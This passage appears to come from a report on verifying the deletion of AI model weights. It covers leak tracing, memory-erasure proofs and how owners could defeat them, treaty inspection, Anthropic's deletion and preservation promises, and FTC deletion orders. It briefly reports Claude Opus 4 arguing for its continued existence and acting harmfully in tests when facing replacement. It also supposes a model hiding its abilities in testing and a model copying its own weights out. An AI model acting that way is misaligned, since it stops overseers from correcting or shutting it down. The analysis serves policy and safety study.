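A second log helps if it fails for different reasons. If network logs independently catch 80% of the leaks that storage logs miss, only 4% of leaks escape both, and the remaining risk falls to 0.2%. But if one leak in ten uses a route that neither log covers, such as a drive carried out of the building, checking the same logs further can't reduce the risk below about 0.5%.

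### Tracing a leak to its source

When a copy turns up, a watermark can help the developer find out who leaked it. Suppose a developer gives the weights to 20 partners. In each partner's copy, it nudges the same 1,000 weights up or down in a different random pattern. If someone posts the model online, the developer compares those 1,000 weights with its 20 patterns. An unaltered copy will match one pattern completely and each of the others at about half of the weights.

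The method can also work on an altered copy. If further training leaves only 700 of the 1,000 weights matching the pattern, that is still far more than chance could explain, since an unrelated pattern would match about 500, give or take 16. Rounding the weights to 4 bits could erase very small nudges, so the developer would have to make them large enough to survive without harming the model. Two partners can also compare their copies to find the differences and obscure the pattern.

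The UK AI Security Institute compares watermarks and methods for studying a model's "heritage", or ancestry, to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, because people can get around them with some effort but they are still useful. The institute thinks the main obstacle to using them will probably be building them into the sites that distribute models.

A watermark points to the partner whose copy leaked, but not necessarily to the person responsible, because a thief may have broken into the partner's systems. The developer also has to find and examine the leaked weights, which is impossible if a thief runs the model in private. Identifying the source doesn't disable any copies. Mistral had watermarked miqu, for example, but the files stayed online. Watermarks help mainly before a leak, because partners who know their copy is traceable have more reason to guard it.

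### Overwriting a whole device as proof

An inspector checking one particular machine can demand stronger evidence than a log. Reading every physical block of its memory would be the most reliable test, but *Security of IoT Device* (2022), a paper on flash memory, calls this far too slow and expensive in practice. It is easier to make the machine fill its memory with other data.

Perito and Tsudik proposed this test, a proof of secure erasure, in 2010 for small devices such as wireless sensors. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, describe an exchange between the device and a trusted computer, the verifier:

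1. The verifier sends the device random data that exactly fills its writable memory.
2. The device stores the data, which overwrites whatever was there before.
3. The device uses the last part of the data, at least 128 bits, as a key. With it, the device calculates a keyed digest of the rest, which is a short number that depends on the key and on every other bit.
4. The verifier performs the same calculation and checks that the two digests match.

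The key comes last so that the device has to store all the random data before it can start computing the keyed digest. With an ordinary hash, the device could process the data as it arrived and discard it, leaving the old contents in place. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that passes has no room left for its old contents.

On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and calculating the digest took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the method. Data centers have far more storage. The 504-GPU cluster described earlier had about 2,252 terabytes of shared storage, which would take three weeks to fill over a 10-gigabit link. Its owner would first have to move every other project's data elsewhere, and inspectors would then have to check that storage too.

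Perito and Tsudik suggest speeding up the digest by having the device process only a random sample of blocks. If old data still occupies a share *s* of the memory and the verifier samples *t* blocks, the chance of detecting it is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵗ. This suits model weights because they are large. A 0.5-terabyte file takes up 5% of a 10-terabyte drive, so sampling 100 blocks would detect it with 99.4% probability.

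In later designs, the verifier sends only a short random number, and the device has to run a calculation whose results fill its memory. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven protocols, old and new, on three microcontrollers with at most 440 kilobytes of memory. None was best in every setting. One design with a formal security proof can guarantee the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. On a 32-terabyte drive, that would leave room for 62 copies of the 4-bit model.

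These protocols were made for removing malware from cheap devices, and their assumptions are harder to meet when the machine's owner is the suspect. Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has changed the hardware, but an owner could attach a drive that the verifier doesn't know about. An owner could also hide data in the spare area of an SSD. The example drive in NIST's guidance has 124 gigabytes of flash that its user can't reach. If the owner reprogrammed the controllers of five such drives, their spare areas could hold a 4-bit copy of the weights and the drives would still pass the test.

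The original protocol also assumes that the device gets no outside help. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, note that such tests are "trivially defeated" if another machine can calculate the answer. Their own protocols relax the assumption by timing the device's replies, but only work if any helper is relatively slow to reach, and a helper in the next rack would be very fast. Light covers 300 meters in a microsecond, so even a reply that arrived within a microsecond could have come from a helper up to 150 meters away. In a data center, unplugging the network cables would be safer than relying on timing.

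*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) adapts memory-filling calculations to GPUs to measure how busy a GPU is without relying on its own usage reports. It doesn't use these calculations to prove that the GPU has erased anything.

Even a perfect test would show only that one device held no copy at one moment. The formal definition in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) requires the device's entire writable memory to match the verifier's data at some step of the exchange. An engineer could copy the weights to a portable drive on Monday, let the server pass the test on Tuesday and copy them back on Wednesday. To rule that out, inspectors would need to simultaneously test every device that could hold the weights, including those they haven't been told about.

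### Deletion that physics can certify

Quantum physics allows a stronger kind of proof, but only for information that its holder has not yet been able to read. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) explains the goal with a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe unopened has given up its contents, even if they learn the combination the next day. No certificate can give the same assurance for ordinary digital data, because someone who returns an encrypted file may have kept a copy, which they can decrypt once they get the key.

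Unlike ordinary data, an unknown quantum state can't be copied reliably. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the sender stores random bits in qubits, the basic units of quantum information, which can be single particles of light. The sender prepares each qubit in one of two ways, A or B, and doesn't tell the recipient which. Measuring a qubit in the matching way reveals its bit, while measuring it in the other way gives a random result and destroys the bit.

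The sender uses the A bits to scramble the message and keeps the B bits as a test. To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in way B and sends back the results. This measurement destroys the A bits, so even the key can no longer unscramble the message. The sender then checks the results for the B qubits against the B bits. A recipient who tried to save the A bits by measuring everything in way A would get each test bit right only half the time. With 20 test bits, the chance of passing would be about one in a million. The real scheme would use many more qubits, and it tolerates a few errors because quantum equipment is noisy.

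The sender and recipient need only prepare and measure one qubit at a time, which Broadbent and Islam consider feasible with current technology. But the guarantee applies only if the recipient gets the key after the deletion. Someone who has both the key and the qubits can read the message and copy it. Running a model on a GPU requires this kind of access, because the GPU can't use the weights until they are decrypted.

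Certified deletion could therefore protect at most an encrypted backup that the storage company never opens. Encoding a 2-terabyte model directly would take more than 16 trillion qubits, so it would be more practical for a developer to encrypt the file in the ordinary way and encode only its 256-bit key in qubits. The company would have to preserve those qubits for as long as it kept the backup, which is much harder than measuring them on arrival.

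Researchers have since extended the idea. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) considers users who upload encrypted data to a quantum cloud server. It notes that checking a certificate in the original scheme requires a secret key, so an outside inspector couldn't do it independently. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes later schemes in which a deleted message stays hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power. All of these schemes require data that starts in quantum form, so they don't protect weight files that already exist as ordinary data.

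### What could treaty inspectors check?

Governments that agreed to limit AI would need to detect cheating by states with large budgets and skilled hackers. Under most proposals, inspectors would monitor chips rather than files. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that software built into AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep a record of each training run, including its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors could then check that the declared training would have produced the weights in the snapshots. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

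Inspectors looking for a forbidden training run would need to examine only a sample of a country's chips, because a large run leaves traces on many of them. Suppose the country has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for the run. If inspectors pick 459 at random, they have a 99% chance of including at least one of those chips. But if the country hides one copy of the finished weights on one of 100,000 drives, inspectors who check 459 drives at random have less than a 0.5% chance of finding it. Shavit acknowledges that weights from a forbidden run could be "copied undetectably" and leaves others to address their spread.

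Later work also focuses on how chips are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared ones. Inspectors could use network taps, power sensors and functions built into the chips, and would also have to look for hidden data centers. These methods could reveal large-scale training or use of a model, but they would not find a copy of the weights on a disconnected drive.

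*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that detects forbidden training from the current a GPU draws. Kimpson recorded this current for 23.4 hours and fitted a statistical model only to permitted work, which was idling and inference. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when the training was disguised in any of five ways. But because inference was permitted, the experiment didn't test whether the monitor could tell an approved model from a secret copy of another one.

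Inspectors would also have trouble finding the few chips needed to run a copy, since seven GPUs can hold a 4-bit trillion-parameter model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that proposed agreements rely largely on controlling hardware, and that earlier research hadn't worked out where enforcement fails as violations need less computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines a draft agreement that combines chip controls with limits on research. Both measures are meant to stop people from developing better models, so neither would remove a model that already exists.

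A more promising approach is to keep the weights in only a few places from the start. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model, because inspectors would have to know where each one is running. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data center and monitoring that data center closely.

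They also discuss limiting how much data can flow in and out of groups of chips. The limit is meant to prevent several groups from training a model together, but it would also slow theft. If inspectors capped a data center's outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte a second, the data center could still send out about 250,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token. Stealing a 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model would take almost six days using the whole connection. A thief who disguised the weights as ordinary answers and used only 1% of the traffic would need about 19 months.

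Other proposals would build the restriction into hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends work on purpose-built devices for holding weights securely, and suggests that countries could use them to support promises about who has access to a model. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes a small chip beneath an AI processor's memory that would monitor the data passing through and certify snapshots of the memory's contents. If a model's weights had never existed outside such devices, inspectors could count the devices and watch them being destroyed, much as they do with nuclear material.

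Barnett doubts that anyone could show that no copy is left of a model trained in the usual way, partly because training makes so many copies. A state that had deleted every copy might still be unable to prove it to others. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" and concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models. If someone trains one anyway, Barnett recommends monitoring the developer's computers and watching for exfiltration, but warns that someone may have exfiltrated the weights before the monitoring began.

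Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates international limits on AI development. This conclusion fits that position, but the technical point doesn't depend on it. Secure hardware could make a hidden copy much less likely if the developer used it from the first checkpoint onward, but nobody has shown that such hardware would withstand a government determined to extract weights from machines it owns.

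Inspectors can also ask the people who worked on the model. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective in checking many kinds of claims, and note that both have strong precedents. An engineer who remembers putting the weights on a spare drive could lead inspectors to a copy that no log or sensor would reveal. If every engineer denies knowing of a copy, inspectors can be more confident that none is left, but someone may be lying or may have forgotten one.

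## Have AI developers promised to delete dangerous models or to keep them?

Anthropic has promised both. From October 2024 to February 2026, its safety policy committed it to deleting the weights of a dangerous model if it could not adequately protect them from theft. In November 2025, it also promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists. The two promises overlapped for 16 weeks, and for some models Anthropic could not have honored both.

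### The promise to delete

The first promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, in force from May 14, 2025, required stronger safeguards for more capable models. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic had to meet two standards, both called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). One covered misuse by people with access to the model, and the other covered theft of its weights by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and similar attackers.

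Section 6.2 set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed these safeguards before they were ready:

1. The chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to set up. Against misuse, Anthropic might block some of the model's answers. Against theft, it might move the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else.
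2. If interim measures could not adequately reduce the risk of misuse, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. It could bring the model back once it met the standard.
3. If interim measures could not adequately reduce the risk of theft, "we will delete model weights".

The third step went further than the second because withdrawing a model stops customers from misusing it but leaves the file where a thief can take it. Anthropic expected to need such restrictions only rarely, because isolated storage was available. Until it met the security standard, Anthropic would also pause training any model at least as capable.

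Anthropic didn't specify in the clause whether it would also delete checkpoints, backups and partners' copies, how quickly it would act, or who would check the result. It promised to rehearse for emergencies, and its examples included pausing training and responding to a security incident involving weights, but not deleting a model. A team that hadn't practiced deletion would be more likely to overlook a backup.

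Version 2.2 also narrowed the list of thieves that the security standard had to stop. It excluded employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic argued that only a few employees could steal a model and that they added little to the overall risk. But the same employees would probably have to carry out a deletion, and they could most easily keep a copy.

### How the clause came and went

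In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) said staff would immediately lock down access to a model's weights if the model passed the next danger level during training, before the safeguards were ready. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would then decide whether the danger "merits deletion of the weights".

The firm promise appeared in version 2.0, on October 15, 2024, in the same words as in version 2.2. In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability level without equivalent protection. Lower requirements would have made deletion less likely, because the promise applied only if Anthropic failed to meet them.

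Anthropic removed the clause in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026, after 16 months. The changelog calls this version a "comprehensive rewrite" and doesn't mention the deletion clause. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. In explaining the broader change, it argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. So it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not commit to following alone.

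Anthropic still plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but it no longer promises to delete a model if those protections fall short. If it clearly leads its competitors in developing a highly capable model, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. The existing weights would stay in storage during such a delay.

Version 3.4, in force from July 8, 2026, did not restore the clause. In it, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even when the policy doesn't require a pause. Anthropic can still delete a model it hasn't promised to keep, but it has no stated duty to do so.

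*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite, argues generally against rigid commitments because a company that predicts the future badly may bind itself to burdensome measures that reduce risk only slightly. Its staff may then follow the rules literally and ignore their purpose. The essay also describes pressures that distorted Anthropic's risk assessments as it prepared for more capable models.

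A deletion clause could add to that pressure, because an employee who concluded that Anthropic could not store a leading model safely would be asking the company to destroy a very expensive asset. The easiest way to avoid this would be to judge the model less dangerous or the storage more secure.

Stricter standards would have made the problem worse. According to the essay, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need protection from state-backed attackers within two years. The employee saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development or restricting it to nearly the same effect. The deletion clause named only the ASL-3 safeguards, but if Anthropic had extended it to the next level, it might have had to delete its best models.

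However, a promise most needs to be binding when keeping it would be expensive. As the essay points out, Anthropic could always revise the policy with its board's approval. It removed the clause before it had to decide whether to keep the promise. Outsiders therefore had no reason to treat the promise as more than a statement of what Anthropic intended at the time.

### The promise to keep

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025) to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The promise also covers models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", and it makes no exception for a model that proves dangerous.

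The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pledge in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. He described it as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, although he assumed Anthropic was already keeping its weights. Other developers can also keep old models without promising to. OpenAI retired GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then quickly brought GPT-4o back after users protested, so the company must still have had the weights.

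Storing a model costs much less than running it. Twenty retired models with a trillion parameters each would fill 40 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Keeping one copy of each ready to answer users would occupy at least 500 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Anthropic says it still retires models because the cost of offering them rises roughly in proportion to their number.

A promise to keep weights is also much easier to fulfill than a promise to delete them. Anthropic needs only one intact copy to honor the pledge, whereas one overlooked copy would defeat a deletion. While both promises were in force, moving a dangerous model to an isolated network could have satisfied both. They conflicted only if Anthropic decided that even isolated storage was not safe enough:

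| Type of model | Deletion clause | Preservation pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Released to the public | Delete | Keep |
| In significant use inside Anthropic | Delete | Keep |
| Trained and tested, but never deployed | Delete | Not covered |

Anthropic did not say whether its promise to delete weights or its promise to keep them would take priority. In February 2026 it resolved the conflict by dropping the deletion clause, leaving only the promise to keep the weights.

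Anthropic's pledge doesn't cover models that never get past testing. If a new model fails its safety tests and Anthropic decides not to use it, the company can delete the weights without breaking the pledge. But AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic didn't define "significant" use, so it is unclear how much internal use would require the company to keep a model.

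### Why keep a retired model?

Anthropic gave four reasons for the pledge. The simplest is that some users prefer an older model to its replacement. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic formally retired the model, released in March 2024, on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to software developers. Anthropic has not promised to keep every retired model available.

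Researchers also need old models for comparison. If they invent a better test in 2027, they may want to know how a 2024 model would have performed on it. They would have to run the old model to find out, because its saved conversations wouldn't include answers to the new test.

For the same reason, weights can be useful evidence after an accident or attack. Investigators with a working copy can repeat the events, change one instruction at a time and see when the model's behavior changes. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned a detailed review after any case where a model became too dangerous during training. That review would be harder if the executives had already deleted the model. Swiss officials created a similar problem when they destroyed the Tinner files while the prosecution was under way.

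The third reason, which Anthropic calls its most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic now interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but it doesn't promise to act on them. Simon Willison, the programmer who timed the Fable 5 shutdown, supports archiving weights but rejects this argument. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he describes current models as a "stateless bag of floating point numbers".

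The last reason is that models may act harmfully when they expect to be replaced. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but acted harmfully in some tests that left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less threatening if their weights are kept, but its announcement includes no experiment showing that the pledge has this effect.

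The argument, if right, also counts against the old deletion clause. If a model learned from its training data that Anthropic deletes models for being too dangerous, it would have a reason to hide its abilities during testing. Nobody has shown that a model has done this because of the clause.

### The case for breaking the pledge

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that these reasons make a considerable case for keeping weights, but he argues in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic should not have made an unconditional promise.

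He first argues that safety tests are weak. Since GPT-4 appeared in 2023, people have often found new abilities in models for months after their release, and a capable model might deliberately perform badly on a test. He therefore imagines that Anthropic releases a model and later finds that it is extremely dangerous, perhaps because it can help design biological weapons. Anthropic would have to shut it down quickly. If the company then kept the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them out of the company's systems.

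Häggström says that if the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless, and Anthropic should break its pledge to keep them. If such a situation is plausible, Anthropic should not have made the pledge.

He also rejects preservation as a way to stop models from resisting shutdown. He argues that if a company adopts a policy because it fears how its AI would react to the opposite policy, it should not have developed and deployed that AI. This is a strong objection to building such models, but it is less useful to a company that has already built one and has to decide what to do with it.

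Mowshowitz expects future models to know how companies treated earlier ones and to form expectations from that history. So he thinks a company that wants cooperation from models later should start cooperating with them now, even if it is unsure whether they have any moral status. He also thinks the arguments about users, research and shutdown are good, and that companies have to take the possibility of model welfare seriously.

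Mowshowitz and Häggström disagree more about the rare dangerous model than about ordinary retired ones. When discussing models' preferences, Mowshowitz advises companies to make only promises they are confident they can keep. Häggström's example is a case in which Anthropic might not want to keep its promise to preserve a model. An exception for severe danger would answer Häggström's main objection and still protect nearly every retired model. But it would also make the promise less reassuring to models, since the exception might cover those most capable of resisting shutdown.

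By the time anyone discovers that a model is dangerous, its weights may have spent months on serving machines in several regions, where attackers had many more opportunities to steal them than they would with a single offline copy. Deleting the model instead of keeping one such copy may therefore add little safety, though news of the discovery could attract thieves who had shown no interest in the model before.

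A mistaken deletion is permanent. Anthropic restored Fable 5 within three weeks after the US government restricted access to it in June 2026. If it had deleted the model, it would have had to train a replacement. But that episode concerned a way around the model's safeguards, and the safeguard Anthropic added would not help if thieves obtained the weights.

### Offline storage, shared custody and a deletion date

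A reader commenting on Häggström's essay suggested a compromise in which Anthropic would keep a dangerous model in an offline, high-security facility, let safety researchers study it for a while, and set a date for permanent deletion.

Offline storage addresses two of Häggström's concerns well. A model on an unplugged drive isn't running, so it can't copy itself, and another AI can't reach it through a network. It is also easier to protect than a hosted model because it doesn't have to serve customers. The main remaining danger is that someone with access to the building could carry the drive out in a pocket.

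Studying the model makes its storage less secure, because the facility would need enough GPUs to run it and people would have to bring in software and take out results. A vault that nobody enters protects the weights better, but the model can then serve only as a reserve. Anthropic could keep the drive locked away and connect it to an isolated cluster only for approved experiments, but staff would have to erase the cluster's copies each time.

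Shared custody could limit what any one person or company does with the stored copy. In 2024, Anthropic planned to require more than one person's approval for access to its weights. But if everyone who gives approval works for Anthropic, its management can still decide to bring the model back. If the encryption key were split with outsiders, management would need their agreement too.

Suppose any three of five shares can rebuild the key, and Anthropic holds two while a university, a government institute and a foreign partner hold one each. Anthropic can't restore the model unless at least one outsider agrees. The outsiders can enforce a deletion even if Anthropic changes its mind, because if all three destroy their shares, the remaining two can't rebuild the key. The outsiders can't run the model by themselves because only Anthropic has the encrypted file.

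Like any deletion that relies on destroying an encryption key, this arrangement would fail if anyone had kept a spare key or an unencrypted copy of the weights. It also depends on the outsiders being independent and careful.

Anthropic promises to keep the weights only for the company's lifetime. Mowshowitz noticed this weakness and suggests arranging for others to take over if the company closes. The three outsiders could do this if they also had the encrypted file, but together they could then run the model without Anthropic's consent.

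A fixed deletion date would limit how long the stored copy could be stolen, and the company would not have to make the decision during a crisis. But the date is hard to choose. Casper and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that the best open-weight models stay within a year of the best closed ones. If that holds, a thief who steals a leading model after two years may gain little that is not already free to download. A distant date would therefore destroy the weights only after the period when a theft would do the most harm.

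A deletion date three months away would reduce the risk more, but might not give researchers enough time to understand what went wrong. A court could also order the company to keep the model as evidence. Anthropic would break its preservation pledge if it set any deletion date within the company's lifetime for a model the pledge already covers.

Developers can also postpone a deletion date they set for themselves. Anthropic's firm promise to delete weights lasted 16 months, so a deletion scheduled two years ahead under that policy could have lapsed before it was due. Outside keyholders who had agreed to destroy their shares of the key on a set date could do so without the developer's permission.

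## What have legal orders to delete or recall achieved?

A company can't drop an order from a court or regulator the way Anthropic dropped its own promise to delete a model. The best-known examples are model deletion orders, which require a company to delete a model it built from wrongly obtained data. Lawyers also call this algorithmic disgorgement, after an older remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the first such order to 2019, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued one against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and names nine more FTC cases since then.

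These orders deal with unlawful data practices. If a developer trained a dangerous model entirely on lawful data, the FTC would probably have no grounds to order its deletion. The cases are still evidence of what happens when a government orders a company to delete a model.

### Everalbum's face recognition models (2021)

Everalbum launched a photo-storage app called Ever in 2015. The app could group photos by the people in them. To build this feature, the company trained face recognition models on its users' photos combined with public datasets. It also sold face recognition to businesses.

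The FTC alleged that Everalbum had switched on face recognition for all mobile users outside three US states and the European Union, and given them no way to turn it off. The company had also promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. In a letter about the case, the FTC (2021) explained that both counts of its complaint accused Everalbum of misrepresenting its practices. The alleged offense was therefore deceiving users, and the company had gained the models through that deception.

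Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In earlier settlements, Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but both kept the algorithms developed with the disputed data. According to the Harvard law publication JOLT Digest, FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum terms an "important course correction". Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), a law firm's briefing, compares the terms to the rule that keeps illegally obtained evidence, and whatever it leads to, out of a trial.

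The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete two other things:

- the face embeddings, which are sets of numbers describing a face, of every user who had not expressly agreed to their creation
- any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with images or other biometric information from Ever's users.

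Everalbum had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that a law, court or government agency required it to keep, but had to describe what it kept and why. Once the requirement ended, it had 30 days to delete the material and swear that it had done so. This is a sensible way to handle legal holds, because it postpones deletion without canceling it.

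The order also let the FTC check compliance by demanding records at ten days' notice, interviewing willing employees and posing as a customer. These powers last for 20 years, and each violation of the order could bring a civil penalty. But the FTC didn't require an outside auditor or a particular method of erasure. The deletion clause doesn't mention backups or copies that customers might hold.

The order became final in early May 2021, so Everalbum had until early August to delete the models. Everalbum had already closed the app in September 2020. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the company said it had deleted the data and algorithms before the settlement was final. The order may therefore have added little except a sworn confirmation and the threat of penalties.

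Everalbum later changed its name to Paravision, and its chief executive swore to a compliance report on May 5, 2022. Paravision covers the deletion in one sentence of the report, stating that it submitted its statements on time and that they confirmed the deletion. The report doesn't list the models, count the copies or explain how staff erased them, though the earlier statements may have been more detailed. It also mentions no inspection by the FTC or anyone else, so it isn't evidence that anyone independently verified the deletion.

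Even this information became public only because a nonprofit asked for it. World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* explains that the FTC agreed to publish the report so people could see it without filing freedom-of-information requests.

Paravision still sells face recognition technology. It says it trained this technology only on public datasets, images of consenting employees, and images bought from foreign suppliers that had to obtain consent. It also says the technology ranks among the best in the world in US government tests. If the sworn statements are true, the order eliminated particular models but left the company able to build others.

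An old model can also help train a new one, for example by generating artificial images for it. The new model might then count as developed "in part" from the old users' photos, but an inspector would need detailed training records to discover the connection.

### What did later orders require?

The FTC has used similar wording in later cases, with some important differences.

| Year | Company | What it had to delete besides the data |
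|---|---|---|
| 2022 | WW International, formerly Weight Watchers | Models developed from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children |
| 2023 | Edmodo, an education platform | Models developed from information it had collected unlawfully |
| 2023 | Ring, a camera maker | Models developed by reviewing and labeling customers' recordings, unless deletion was "technically infeasible" |
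| 2024 | Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Models derived from photos and videos of its customers |
| 2024 | Avast, a security software company | Models, algorithms and software based on the disputed data |
| 2024–2025 | The data companies X-Mode, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla | Models and other products developed from specified data |

Ring's exception could matter a great deal for a large model, because a company might argue that it can't remove the model from old backups without destroying everything else in them. The FTC would need technical experts to judge that claim. The Rite Aid order was broader in one respect, because the company also had to direct third parties to delete the images and anything developed from them. This was closer to a recall, but it depended on Rite Aid knowing who the third parties were.

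The FTC doesn't always ask for models to be deleted. In 2023, it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings and using them to improve its Alexa assistant. The resulting order barred Amazon from training models on recordings it was supposed to delete, but let it keep the models it already had.

Wilf-Townsend describes what each company had to delete, but mentions no outside expert who confirmed that a model was gone. He also notes that the FTC's authority to order model deletion had never been challenged in court. The evidence so far comes only from fairly specialized models, and no developer of a leading general-purpose model has had to delete one under these orders.

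### Should a few unlawful files condemn a whole model?

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, accepts much of the case for model deletion. A company ordered to delete only its data may keep most of the benefit it wanted from that data. Its model might still reveal private information or be used to draw conclusions about people who were never in the data. He cites an experiment in which Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorized pieces of training data from ChatGPT.

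Deletion also saves a regulator from calculating a fine large enough to deter a rich company. And it could help people who sue over a loss of privacy, since courts are often reluctant to put a monetary value on that loss.

But he argues that the FTC's wording creates a "no bad bytes" rule, under which any amount of unlawful data means the whole model must be destroyed. He estimates that Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of the 13 trillion tokens that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. If using them had been unlawful, OpenAI would have to destroy GPT-4, even though the model could write software and translate documents almost as well if trained without them. The same would be true of a single 500-word blog post, which is roughly one token in 20 billion, at about four tokens for every three words.

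Ordinary disgorgement takes only the profit that resulted from the wrongdoing. Wilf-Townsend expects that without a similar limit on deletion orders, companies will avoid building useful models for fear of losing them over a small mistake. Someone with a minor claim could also threaten a company's most valuable product and demand a large settlement.

Some supporters of the remedy see its severity as an advantage, because large technology companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. Wilf-Townsend agrees that a penalty may have to exceed the harm, since regulators don't catch every offender, but he objects to a penalty that has no connection to the harm.

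He suggests that a judge start by estimating how much the model is worth and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. If most of the value does, deletion is usually fair. If not, the judge should consider whether the company knowingly broke the law, how much harm the model would continue to cause, and how destroying it would affect other people who use it.

He compares the problem to a building that extends slightly onto a neighbor's land. Courts often let the building's owner pay for the land if the intrusion is small, the mistake was innocent and demolition would be very expensive. They are much less lenient with a builder who knew the building would cross the boundary.

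A judge should also look for a less drastic remedy. The company could filter the model's answers, train it further or try to remove the disputed knowledge, although current removal methods are imperfect. It might instead pay the plaintiff each time the model produces protected material.

This is a convincing account of fairness between a company and the people whose data it misused. It also makes deletion least likely for the largest general-purpose models, because one person's data rarely accounts for much of their value. The alternatives to deletion all leave a working model, and a separate filter works only while the company controls how people use the model.

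A private plaintiff who wins a deletion order might not enforce it either, because, as Wilf-Townsend notes, the company could pay the plaintiff to give up that right. He sees this as a reasonable way to save a valuable model, but it would work poorly for a dangerous model because the people at risk would not be part of the agreement.

In its 2023 copyright complaint against OpenAI, *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporated its articles. US copyright law allows, but doesn't require, a judge to order the destruction of items used to make unlawful copies.

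### Two assurances of deletion that failed

In 2015, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica. It demanded that everyone who had received the data destroy it, and Cambridge Analytica certified that it had done so. Facebook relied on that certificate for more than a year. In March 2018, it announced that it had received reports that some of the data still existed, but Cambridge Analytica insisted that it had deleted everything. A former employee and journalists brought the allegations to light.

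The FTC's 2019 order required Cambridge Analytica to delete the algorithms it had built as well as the data. By then, the company had filed for bankruptcy. A regulator can't easily supervise a deletion when the business has closed and its staff have left, possibly with copies.

Google's Street View cars, which photograph roads for its maps, also recorded fragments of emails and other traffic from unprotected Wi-Fi networks. In November 2010, Google formally undertook to delete the British data. In July 2012, it told the UK's Information Commissioner's Office that it still had some, which it had found while manually inspecting thousands of disks, and apologized for the error. The following June, the regulator ordered Google to delete the remaining data within 35 days.

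Neither case involved model weights. Both became known because the assurance turned out to be false, so we can't use them to estimate how often such assurances are wrong. A weight file is easier to find than fragments of Wi-Fi traffic, unless it is on a disconnected disk. Google reported its own mistake, but a company that wanted to keep a model could store a copy on such a disk and falsely certify that it had deleted the model.

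### The European Union's power to recall a model

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, even if no unlawful data was involved. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over such models only since August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by.

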